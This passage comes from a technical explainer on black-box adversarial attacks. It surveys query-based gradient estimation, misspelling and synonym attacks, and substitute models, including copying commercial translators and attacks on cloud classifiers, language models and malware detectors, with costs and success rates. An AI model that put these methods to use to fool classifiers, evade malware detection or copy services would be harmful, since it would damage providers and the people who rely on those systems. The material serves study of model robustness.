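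A cheaper method changes all the numbers at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, adapted natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimates the gradient from random directions. The attacker draws a random direction u, measures the target's probability P a short way along it and the same distance the other way, and multiplies u by the difference. Averaging over m directions gives

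g ≈ (1/(2mσ)) Σ [P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)]u

where σ sets the distance. Directions in which the probability rises steeply count most, so the average leans towards the gradient. The lean is slight. For an input of 268,203 numbers, an estimate from 50 directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.014 with the true gradient. But the errors of successive estimates point in different directions and partly cancel, while the small correct part adds up over many steps. Each step uses only the sign of the estimate, as in FGSM.

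In 1,000 targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05, this method succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries.

FGSM needs nothing except the signs, which raises the question of whether an attacker has to estimate the sizes at all. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, search for the signs directly. Their method, SignHunter, works as follows:

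1. Choose a random sign for every number in the image and measure the loss after a step in that direction.
2. Flip all the signs and measure again. Undo the flip if the loss is lower than the best so far.
3. Do the same with the first half of the signs, then the second half, then each quarter, and so on down to single signs.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that a complete search does at least as well as FGSM if the loss is close to linear over the step. For an Inception-v3 image, that guarantee requires 1,048,576 queries, about twice as many as finite differences need to estimate the whole gradient. Flipping the signs one by one would need only 268,204. The search saves queries by stopping early, since flipping large blocks of signs can raise the loss a great deal in the first few queries.

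An attacker can afford to stop early because most of the signs hardly matter. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly gave FGSM the correct signs for only the 30% of coordinates with the largest gradients, it still caused misclassification about 70% of the time. The published version of the work, *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (2020), reports an average of 579 queries against a standard ImageNet model and 12 against an MNIST model. (These attacks only had to cause some mistake, so one can't compare them directly with the 11,550 queries of the targeted attacks.)

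### A text API accepts only tokens

All three methods send the model an input a short distance from the original. In the small model, a finite difference with h = 0.1 for the first number in the embedding of "good" uses the loss on "good the fine" with "good" at (1.1, 0.2) and at (0.9, 0.2). The losses are 0.185 and 0.227, and their difference divided by 0.2 is −0.21, the same value backpropagation gave. But a text API looks up the embeddings itself, and no word has either of these embeddings, so a user cannot send them.

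One could treat each swap as a very long finite difference and solve for the gradient. Replacing "good" with "fine" moves the embedding by (−0.4, −0.6) and raises the loss by 0.022. Replacing it with "the" moves it by (−1, −0.2) and raises the loss by 0.318. If the loss were linear, these two measurements would give a gradient of (−0.36, 0.20) at "good". The true gradient is (−0.21, 0.105), so the signs are right but the sizes are far too large. The calculation also requires the embeddings, which the attacker doesn't have, and for embeddings of 768 numbers it would take at least 768 swaps at every position.

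There is also little reason to reconstruct the gradient this way, because the gradient only estimates the effect of a swap, and one query measures that effect exactly.

### Counting the swaps

"Good the fine" has three positions with three possible replacements each, which makes nine swaps. If the API returns the probability of A at every position, nine queries give the true ranking:

| Swap | Actual rise in loss | Rank by the gradient |
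|---|---|---|
| good → dull | 0.909 | 1 |
| fine → dull | 0.460 | 4 |
| the → dull | 0.324 | 2 |
| good → the | 0.318 | 3 |
| fine → the | 0.124 | 5 |
| good → fine | 0.022 | 6 |
| fine → good | −0.007 | 7 |
| the → fine | −0.109 | 8 |
| the → good | −0.115 | 9 |

In this tiny model, score access is better than a single gradient, but the number of queries grows with the vocabulary. A text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow 999,980 single-token swaps, so finding the best one takes about a million queries. Making that swap changes the ranking of the others, so an attacker who wants five edits and repeats the full search each time needs about five million queries.

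Ilyas and colleagues report that in 2018 one commercial image classifier charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, using a million queries to find a single replacement in one short text would cost about $2,400.

Text attackers therefore have to test far fewer swaps. They can first find the position that matters most, which takes 20 queries, and then try replacements only there, which takes about 50,000. If they limit the replacements to 15 words of similar meaning, one edit takes only 35 queries in total. This may miss the best swap, but most of the other 49,985 or so candidates would have changed the meaning or ruined the sentence.

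### Probabilities missing from the list

An API may return only the most probable tokens. If it returns five and the fifth has a probability of 0.01, a label that isn't on the list has a probability of at most 0.01 and a cross-entropy loss of at least 4.6. The attacker can't tell whether the label's probability is 0.009 (a loss of 4.7) or a billionth (a loss of 20.7). The missing tokens share the remaining probability, which sometimes gives a tighter bound. If the five add up to 0.995, the missing label has a probability of at most 0.005 and a loss of at least 5.3.

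This kind of censoring does little harm to an untargeted attack on a classifier. The correct label starts at the top of the list, and the attacker can follow its probability all the way down until another label overtakes it. If the API returns only the top label and its probability, the signal ends at the moment of success. (With two labels, it never ends, because one probability gives the other.)

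In a sequence, the labels at some positions may drop off the list while the attacker is still working on others. The attacker can then use the bound, here 4.6, as the loss at those positions. This caps the loss, which isn't necessarily a disadvantage, since very improbable tokens can otherwise dominate the average. With the bounded loss 1 − p, missing labels hardly matter, because each has p below 0.01 and so contributes between 0.99 and 1.

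Returning only the top five probabilities hinders targeted attacks much more, because the target usually starts outside that list. If a swap raises the target's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, its loss falls from 13.8 to 6.9. This is a large improvement, but the attacker can't distinguish the swap from a useless one because neither probability appears in the top five.

In one example, Chen and colleagues tried to make Inception-v3 label a picture of a bagel "grand piano". The network initially gave "bagel" a probability of 97.0%, "dough", its fifth most likely label, 0.01%, and "grand piano" 0.0006%. The attack succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries, using the probabilities of all 1,000 classes. If the network had returned only its top five labels, the attack would have had no signal to start from, because "grand piano" was not among them.

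Ilyas and colleagues solved this problem by starting from a picture of the target class, so the target was on the list from the first query. They then moved the picture towards the original in steps, keeping the target on the list and raising its probability between steps. Even when the API returned only the top label and its probability, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, though the median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 49,624. With no probabilities, it succeeded 90% of the time on a smaller sample, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

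They also used the method in a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for a few labels, and these scores didn't add up to 1.

A text attacker could use this idea by starting with a text that already produces the target and restoring the original words one at a time, as long as the target stays on the list. But words can't change gradually as pixels can, so a half-restored sentence may be nonsense.

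### Probabilities for the model's own words only

For translation, the attacker also needs probabilities for the reference translation, not just for the model's own output. Suppose the reference is "the dog sleeps", but after an edit to the source the model writes "a dog sleeps", with "a" at 0.5 and "the" at 0.4 in the first position. If the API lists both, the attacker knows that the loss on "the" is 0.92. In the second position, the API returns the probability of "dog" after "a", but the sequence loss needs the probability of "dog" after "the", which the model never computed. After the first word where the output differs from the reference, the loss on the reference is unavailable, even if the API returns probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

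An untargeted attacker can work around this by using the model's original translation as the reference and raising the loss on its early tokens until one of them changes. After that, the attacker can tell whether the translation is wrong only by checking the new text. A targeted attacker has to work from left to right, because the probability of the second target token is useful only once the model writes the first one, and so on through the sentence.

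If the API allows users to supply the beginning of the answer, they can reproduce teacher forcing. They supply the reference up to a given position, request one more token, and look up the next reference token in the returned list of probabilities. This takes one query per output position, so computing the loss for a 20-token translation takes 20 queries instead of one forward pass. The list still omits improbable tokens, which may include the reference token.

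OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide that the company has since archived, describes an option that returns the log probability of each output token, along with up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. In the current reference, OpenAI gives a token's log probability if the token is among the 20 most likely. In both documents, the probabilities are for text that the model writes, so the option doesn't score a reference translation that the user already has.

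When the model outputs a token outside the 20 most probable, the API returns −9999.0 as a placeholder for its log probability. Anyone computing a sequence loss from these values should filter out the placeholder first. In a 20-token output where the other 19 tokens each have a loss of 0.1, one placeholder raises the average loss from 0.1 to about 500. The placeholder can appear only when the model samples its tokens, because a model that always picks the most probable token stays within the top 20.

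Access also depends on whether the model uses reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's API reference points to a separate guide for the parameters that reasoning models don't support. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI offered log probabilities only with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, they would have been harder to use anyway, because the probability of an answer would depend on the steps the model had just written.

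Sentiment and topic tasks avoid most of these problems. If a user asks a language model for a single label, the loss depends on the first output token or the first few, and the output doesn't have to follow a reference text. The user should add up the probabilities of different spellings, such as "Positive" and "positive", because the model may divide its probability between them.

### DeepWordBug

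*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which queries the model to find the important tokens and then misspells them. To score a token, it replaces the token with "unknown", the entry a word model uses for words outside its dictionary, and measures how far the prediction score falls. Gao and colleagues call this drop the Replace-1 score. Scoring every token takes one query per token, plus one for the original text.

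In the small model, "the" can stand in for the unknown token because its embedding is (0, 0). Replacing "good" with "the" raises the loss by 0.318, replacing "fine" raises it by 0.124, and replacing "the" with itself leaves it unchanged. This ranks the positions "good", "fine", "the", the same order as ranking them by the best swap at each position, whereas ranking by gradient length put "the" first.

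Gao and colleagues tried three other scores, which compare predictions on shortened texts. The head score is the change in the prediction when a token is added to only the text before it. The tail score is the change when the token is added to only the text after it. The combined score is a weighted sum of the two.

After ranking the tokens, the attack alters the highest-ranked ones by substituting, deleting or inserting a letter, or by swapping two adjacent letters. It picks new letters at random, which is enough against a word-level model because the model maps both "Texm" and "Tezam", misspellings of "Team", to the same "unknown" token.

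They tested the attack on eight datasets of news, reviews, questions and e-mails, with a budget of 30 edits per text. The victims were an LSTM that reads words and a convolutional network that reads characters. The table gives the average fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 45% counts as 50%:

| How the attack chooses tokens | Word LSTM | Character network |
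|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Size of the gradient | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| Replace-1 score | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Head score | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Tail score | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Combined score | 64.4% | 30.4% |

(The 16.5% seems to contain a slip. For AG News, the paper lists a fall in accuracy from 90.5% to 48.5% as 10.13%, when it should be 46.4%. If the two accuracies are right, the average is 21.0%.)

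Surprisingly, attacks without the gradient did much better than one with it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient measures a token's importance poorly. That is fair for the size of the gradient, which ignores where the replacement lies in embedding space. The Replace-1 score measures the change that a misspelling will cause in the word model's output. An attacker with the weights could use the gradient to estimate the same change, as HotFlip does for its flips, or run the same forward passes. So the table compares two ways of ranking tokens, and it doesn't show that losing the gradient is an advantage.

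A budget of 30 edits is also very large for short texts. The average AG News story has 40.6 words, so 30 edits can misspell about three quarters of them, compared with the 16% that Gao and colleagues report for an average e-mail in their spam dataset. The word LSTM's accuracy on AG News fell to 21.3%, which is worse than guessing among four classes, but a person might struggle with the misspelled stories too. The character network's result is more convincing because its inputs average about 600 characters, and changing 30 of them cut its AG News accuracy from 90.0% to 30.8%.

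The attack needs very few queries. Computing the Replace-1 score takes about 42 queries for an average AG News story split into words and about 600 for one split into characters. However, much of the attack's effectiveness came from the unknown token. Models that split words into pieces don't need to replace a misspelt word with "unknown", and newer translation models handle ordinary spelling errors far better than older ones did.

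### The Cross-Entropy Attack

DeepWordBug scores each token separately and never checks how its edits work together. The more recent Cross-Entropy Attack, which Ni, Gong and Liu (2025) introduced in *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation*, tests whole combinations of edits. It is named after the cross-entropy method, not the loss. Reuven Rubinstein developed this sampling technique to estimate the probability of rare events, and in the attack the rare event is a text that fools the model.

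For each word, the attack makes a list of replacements that a language model considers plausible in the context and that a thesaurus lists as synonyms. It then runs these steps:

1. Give every replacement for a word the same probability.
2. Draw 100 complete texts, choosing each word at random according to these probabilities.
3. Query the model with all 100. Score each text by how badly the model does on it, multiplied by the text's similarity to the original.
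4. Keep the better half.
5. Set the probability of each replacement to the share of the kept texts that contain it.
6. Repeat from step 2, for up to 50 rounds, then take the most probable choice for each word.

If the Cross-Entropy Attack keeps 50 texts and "film" becomes "movie" in 30 of them, it gives "movie" a probability of 0.6 in the next round. GBDA also optimises a distribution over tokens, but it adjusts that distribution using the gradient instead of counts.

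The score in step 3 depends on what the API returns. If it returns probabilities, the score rises as the correct label's probability falls, until that probability reaches 1/K, where K is the number of labels. Below 1/K, some other label must have a higher probability, so Ni and colleagues see no reason to lower it further. With two labels, this limit is the point where the prediction changes, but with four it's stricter than necessary. For example, if the correct label has probability 0.40 and another has 0.50, the model is already wrong, but the score still rises as 0.40 is reduced to 0.25. If the API returns only labels, the score is zero for every text that the model classifies correctly.

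The success rates on classifiers were:

| Dataset and model | With probabilities | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | 98.0% | 36.9% |
| AG News, TextCNN | 93.8% | 43.8% |
| SST2, BERT | 96.5% | 47.4% |
| SST2, TextCNN | 99.3% | 71.4% |
| IMDB, BERT | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| IMDB, TextCNN | 100.0% | 79.9% |

On SST2, which consists of short film-review sentences, the same search on the same models loses between 20 and 61 points without the probabilities. The scoring rule explains why. If none of the first 100 texts fools the model, they all score zero, and the half selected as better is no better than the rest. The next round then starts from random changes in the probabilities, not from improvements. Long reviews suffer least, perhaps because they have more words to replace, so a random combination is more likely to succeed.

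The labels-only attack did about as well on two small language models as on BERT. It fooled Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) on 37.8% of AG News stories and Gemma 2 (2 billion) on 36.5%.

An attack runs for up to 50 rounds of 100 texts, so it sends at most 5,000 queries, with or without probabilities. Ni and colleagues report running time instead of the actual number of queries. On IMDB, an attack with probabilities took 3.2 seconds on average. Sending all 5,000 queries in that time would require processing more than 1,500 reviews a second, so most runs probably stopped early. Running time on the researchers' own computer is of little use to an API user, who pays for each query and may face a limit on how many to send.

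At the cap, the attack needs over a hundred times as many queries as DeepWordBug does for a news story. In return, it changes far fewer words: an average of 11.0% in its attack on BERT with AG News, all of them replaced by real words. (Ni and colleagues describe DeepWordBug as a gradient method, which is a mistake. Its gradient version was the baseline that it beat.)

For translation, the attack scores each candidate by comparing the model's output with the original reference, using BLEU and a measure of similarity in meaning. It therefore needs no probabilities, but like earlier attacks it can count a correct translation of the altered source as damage. In one published example, it changed "General Edward Hand" to "Admiral Edward Hand" and the BLEU score fell by 19 points, partly because a correct translation of "Admiral" doesn't match the reference.

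## When an API returns only text

Some APIs return a label or a translation but no probabilities. A tester can then count the mistakes in the output but can't see how close the model came to making another. In the small model, replacing "good" with "fine" in "good the fine" raises the loss from 0.205 to 0.227, but the output stays A A A, so the tester can't detect the increase.

Of the nine possible single-word swaps, only the three that insert "dull" clearly change the output. Replacing "good" with "the" leaves A and B tied at the first two positions. The other five swaps produce A A A, although their effects on the loss range from −0.115 to 0.124. Counting changed symbols correctly ranks "good" → "dull" first, with two changes. It doesn't distinguish between the other two swaps that insert "dull", which change one symbol each but raise the loss by 0.460 and 0.324.

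The number of wrong symbols is a step function. Suppose someone with the weights applies a growing sign step to all three words. The cross-entropy rises smoothly, but the number of wrong symbols stays at 0 until ε reaches 0.2, then jumps to 1, to 2 at about 0.39 and to 3 at 0.6. It is constant between jumps, so a search that compares slightly different inputs there finds no difference. A long translation gives a search more information than a sentiment label because it can change at many points, whereas the label can only flip. The Cross-Entropy Attack, for instance, did much worse on classifiers when it had access only to labels.

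### What repeated queries recover

Many APIs draw each output token at random according to its probability. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 20 positions, a translation model produces the translation made up of those tokens only 12% of the time. So if a tester sends the original and the altered sentence once each and gets two different translations, the tester has learned almost nothing about the edit's effect.

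But sampling also lets an attacker estimate the probabilities that the API withholds. The share of samples that begin with the token A estimates the probability of A, which changes smoothly with the input. If the model always picks its most probable token, it returns the same text every time, so repeating the query gives no more information about the probabilities.

With n samples, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many queries. Replacing "good" with "fine" lowers the probability of A at the first position from 0.858 to 0.832. The tester needs about 1,500 samples of each text for this difference to be twice its standard error, and would still miss the effect about half the time. Combining the evidence from all three output symbols reduces this to about 1,050 samples. If the API returned probabilities, one query per text would be enough.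 A handful of samples would reveal a large effect, such as the drop from 0.858 to 0.154 when "dull" replaces "good".

This limitation hinders targeted attacks most, because the target is usually improbable at first. A token with a probability of 0.001 appears about once in 1,000 samples, and estimating its probability to within 10% takes about 100,000 samples. Some APIs also exclude improbable tokens from sampling, so no number of queries will reveal them.

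The provider may also replace the model without notice. If a tester samples the original text on Monday and the altered text on Friday, they may mistake the effect of an update in between for an effect of the edit. Alternating between the two texts avoids this, but a later update can still break a finished attack. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, report that their attacks on commercial translators worked "as of April 2020" and include screenshots.

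### Training a substitute

An attacker can avoid measuring the original model edit by edit by training a substitute and taking gradients from that:

1. Collect ordinary input texts.
2. Send them to the API and store the outputs.
3. Train a model on these pairs, with the API's outputs as the labels.
4. Compute gradients on this substitute and use them to build an adversarial text.
5. Send the text to the original model and check what it returns.

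Only steps 2 and 5 query the API. On the substitute model, the attacker again has logits, embeddings and teacher forcing, and can measure the loss as often as the hardware allows. The adversarial text from step 4 may not transfer to the API's model, because it was made using the substitute.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, demonstrated this route on image classifiers. They had MetaMind, an online service, train a classifier on MNIST digits, and used only the labels that it returned. For one substitute, they started with 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. In each round, they labelled their images through the API, trained the substitute and added a new image for every existing one:

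x + λ·sign(J), with λ = 0.1

Here J is the derivative of the substitute's score for the label that the service gave x. This is a sign step like FGSM's, but it is used to find useful training images by moving in directions that affect the substitute's output. Adding random noise instead produced substitutes that learned nothing. The collection doubles each round, so six rounds give 6,400 images.

The resulting copy recognised only 67.0% of the test digits, compared with 94.97% for the service. FGSM examples made on it with ε = 0.3 still fooled the service 78.72% of the time. A copy that started from 150 MNIST test images had 81.20% accuracy, and its examples fooled the service 84.24% of the time. Attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded 96.19% and 88.94% of the time, respectively, after only 800 queries.

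These rates depend on a large perturbation budget. In a test against a classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, 22.35% of the examples transferred at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. Text attackers can't raise the budget so freely.

Papernot and colleagues explain transfer by the signs of the gradients. FGSM produces the same perturbation on two models if all the signs match, and they found that the signs for the substitute and the original were strongly correlated, most of all at the pixels that matter for recognising a digit. The same comparison makes little sense for text, because two models can have quite different embedding spaces, where the first coordinate in one has nothing to do with the first coordinate in the other. Only the edited text passes from the substitute to the original, so transfer requires the same edits to damage both models.

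Adversarial examples made with a substitute model can fool a network more often than examples made with the network's own gradient. In one experiment, a network had been trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15. FGSM examples with ε = 0.3 fooled it 10.12% of the time when they were made with its own gradient and 38.54% of the time when they were made with a substitute. The training had masked the network's gradient without removing the weakness. When the network was trained at ε = 0.3 instead, only 1.31% of the substitute's examples fooled it.

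### A substitute for a recurrent network

In their paper on recurrent networks, also from 2016, Papernot and colleagues left adapting this method to future work. One obstacle is that the method makes new training inputs by taking a sign step, and a sign step on a text doesn't produce another text.

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms*, attacked detectors that read the sequence of system functions a program calls, much as a language model reads tokens. The detectors returned only a label, malware or harmless. The attack could insert calls but not remove any, because removing one might break the program.

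They trained two networks together. A generator read the sequence and, after each call, selected another call to insert or inserted nothing. A substitute learned to reproduce the detector's labels on both harmless programs and the generator's altered sequences. The generator then used the substitute's gradient to improve its insertions, with the Gumbel-softmax passing the gradient through the choice of calls, as in GBDA. The substitute therefore kept learning from the kinds of sequences the attack produced, and the generator replaced the sign step as a source of training inputs.

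Since an attacker wouldn't know the detector's design, Hu and Tan chose a flexible substitute, a bidirectional LSTM with attention. They also trained the attack and the detectors on different programs. On test programs, six LSTM detectors found between 90.7% and 93.5% of the original malware. Five of them found at most 3.03% of the altered malware, and the sixth found 11.95%. The sixth detector used only its last state to classify a program, and the substitute had also matched its labels less well in training than it matched the other detectors' labels.

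The dataset had only 180 programs, which leaves 36 for testing, perhaps 25 of them malware. One program in 25 is 4%, but the lowest reported detection rate is 0.51%, so the rates must be averages over repeated trials or be based on something smaller than whole programs. The attack queried the detector throughout training, which a service could limit, and Hu and Tan don't report the number of queries.

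### Copying commercial translators

Wallace and colleagues used the substitute approach against the English-German translators of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences from a standard translation dataset, collected the German outputs and trained a large transformer on them. For comparison, the label-only attack on images by Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 2.7 million queries for a single picture. Building a substitute takes many queries and a training run, but the attacker can then reuse it for any number of sentences.

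The data would have cost an estimated $12,803 through Google's paid API or $6,000 through a Bing subscription. Entering the sentences automatically on a free demonstration page would have taken about 6,200 machine hours, but would have cost about $10 on the cheapest rented computers. These figures don't include the cost of training the copy.

To attack a copy, Wallace and colleagues chose swaps from gradient shortlists of 50 tokens for each position. They report that a shortlist of at least 10 was critical for strong results. In the main test, on 200 sentences, the goal was to turn one word of the translation into its antonym. The attack could not insert the translation of the antonym, or a synonym of it, into the source. The results were:

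| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service's BLEU against human references | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Copy's BLEU against human references | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| BLEU between the copy's and the service's outputs | 65.6 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Attack succeeds on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Share of these that also succeed on the service | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |

The copies translated almost as well as the services, and stayed within 0.9 BLEU of them on transcripts of talks, a different kind of text. For Nepali to English, a copy of Google's translator scored 22.0 against Google's 22.1. The attacks transferred much less well than these scores might suggest. Multiplying the last two rows gives an overall success rate of about 19% for Google, 10% for Bing and 18% for Systran. Closer agreement between a copy and its original doesn't predict better transfer here either. The copy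 of Bing agreed with its original more than the copy of Google did, but its attacks transferred about half as often.

An attacker can send several candidates, though, so even a low success rate may be enough. In one published example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a call for help made Google's translation give the temperature as a mild 22°C.

To test whether imitation was worthwhile, Wallace and colleagues also attacked a transformer trained on public human translations, whose training required no queries to Google. Those attacks transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, which they describe as about half the rate for the copy. They are probably comparing it with the 17.5% rate for their search for near-gibberish that still produces a chosen translation, since the antonym attack transferred at 22.0%.

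Phrases optimised over many sentences worked better. Adding the word "Siehe" (German for "see") seven times to the end of a sentence changed Systran's translations almost completely, with a BLEU score of 5.46 against the original translations. Adding seven random tokens instead gave BLEU scores of 62.2 and 58.8. Another phrase made Bing drop the phrase and everything after it from 76 of 100 translations. Wallace and colleagues tried each phrase on only one service, but a phrase that works on many sentences can't depend on the peculiarities of a single sentence.

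### What a defence costs

A service can make its outputs less useful for training a copy. In the defence that Wallace and colleagues tested, the translation system generates 100 alternative translations and discards those that differ too much from its first choice. For each remaining translation, it estimates the gradient that it would produce in a copy being trained. The system doesn't have the attacker's copy, so it uses ten saved versions of a model of its own. It returns the translation whose gradient points furthest from that of the first choice, unless no candidate differs enough to be worth using.

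On a small German-English translator, one setting lowered the copy's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the translator's from 34.6 to 33.8. The translator gave users something other than its first choice 27% to 38% of the time, depending on the setting. The transfer rate of the gibberish attack fell from 38% to between 27.0% and 32.5%.

No such defence is likely to bring the transfer rate to zero, because even two translators trained on separate halves of the same dataset, without copying each other, had a rate of 11.5%. If that is a rough floor, the defence removed 20% to 40% of the additional errors that came from copying. It requires the service to generate 100 translations and compute their gradients for every request, and most requests presumably come from honest users.

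### What the two models need to share

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared 63 classifiers of news topics and film reviews. They first measured transfer between two networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Then they changed one part of the design at a time and recorded how far transfer fell. For a greedy attack that swaps synonyms, the falls on AG News were:

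| What differs between the two models | Fall in transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Tokenisation (words, pieces of words or characters) | 28.6 points |
| Architecture | 19.7 points |
| Pretrained word embeddings | 8.5 points |
| Number of layers | 6.6 points |

The order was the same on film reviews and under a second attack, a genetic search, although the falls under that attack were only 1 to 5 points. Tokenisation probably matters so much because it determines how much of the model's input an edit changes. Replacing one word changes a single vector in a word model but a run of vectors in a character model. A misspelling that a word model treats as "unknown" may leave most of a character model's input intact.

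Transfer also depends on the direction. Examples made on LSTMs fooled other LSTMs 44.8% of the time, but BERT-family models only 19.0% of the time. Examples made on BERT-family models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. BERT models appear to spread their attention over more words, so changing a few words does less harm. A pretrained transformer is probably the best substitute for an attacker who doesn't know the original model's design, since its examples worked reasonably well on every type of model tested.

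All the classifiers for a task had the same training data, so this experiment can't measure how much shared data contributes, but it does suggest that models learn the same shortcuts from that data. Yuan and colleagues found word replacements that fooled all 63 models, such as changing "Nortel Networks" to "Nortel Web" and "executives" to "administrators" in a story about job cuts. "Web" presumably appears mostly in technology stories. This kind of edit exploits a pattern in the dataset more than a fault in any one model. The example also shows a limit of automatic synonyms, because "Networks" is part of the company's name.

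### Fooling only the substitute

An attack that works on the substitute can fail on the original if it exploits a mistake that only the substitute makes. Suppose a substitute for the small model is correct except that "the" subtracts 0.3 from the state instead of adding nothing. Like the original, it outputs A A A for "good the fine", so this text doesn't reveal the mistake. If the attacker changes "fine" to "the", the substitute's last state falls to −0.225 and its output becomes A A B, but the original's last state is +0.225 and its output stays A A A. Changing "fine" to "dull" lowers the last state to −0.775 in the substitute and −0.625 in the original, so both switch to A A B.

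An attacker looking for the smallest edit would have chosen "the", because it is closer to "fine" and also fools the substitute. Continuing until the substitute is confidently wrong makes transfer more likely, but usually requires a larger edit. In *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025), BERT classified three altered versions of a sentence as positive with 75% to 90% confidence. The same versions barely fooled ELECTRA, another transformer, which classified them as positive with 50% to 53% confidence. They didn't fool DistilBERT, even though it is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT.

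Attacking several substitutes together also helps, because an edit that exploits one model's mistake is unlikely to fool the rest. Yuan and colleagues found that examples transferred much better when made on a small group of models than on a single one.

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach by combining four classifiers in several weightings and searching for synonyms that fooled each combination. The search first changes more words than the budget allows, then restores those that matter least. It selects ten of the resulting texts to send to the original model, and the attack succeeds if any of them fools it. Guo and colleagues' GBDA can also use multiple attempts, by drawing many texts from a distribution optimised on another model.

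Liu and colleagues select the ten by testing whether a text still fools the group after small further changes. They reason that a text at a sharp minimum, where the group's confidence is low but rises again with any change, is probably overfitted to the group. The idea is plausible, but their own results give it little support. Against BERT, the selection raised the success rate on AG News from 58.4% to 58.8% and made no difference on Yelp reviews in one comparison. (Another comparison shows a gain of 6.4 points on Yelp, but it gives the full attack a success rate of 99.1%, while the main results give 93.0%.)

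In a test on 100 Yelp reviews, the attack succeeded on 75.3% of reviews against Google Cloud's sentiment service and 64.1% against Alibaba Cloud's. It also beat attacks that query the original model, but these were limited to 100 queries per text. An average IMDB review has more than 200 words, so a method like DeepWordBug would run out of queries before it had scored every word.

Transfer to language models varied more with the task than with the model:

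| Original model | AG News (topics) | Yelp (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

The substitutes were small classifiers, so an attacker doesn't need a substitute of similar size or design. Liu and colleagues don't compare their ten texts with ten random choices of synonyms, so it's hard to tell how much of the success comes from transfer and how much from trying ten times. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

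Evidence on recent translation models is less direct. Kalikman and colleagues chose swaps without using a gradient from any translator, and these worked about equally well on strong and weak translators. But the swaps were allowed to change the meaning of the source, so the results don't show how often a small, meaning-preserving edit transfers between current translators.
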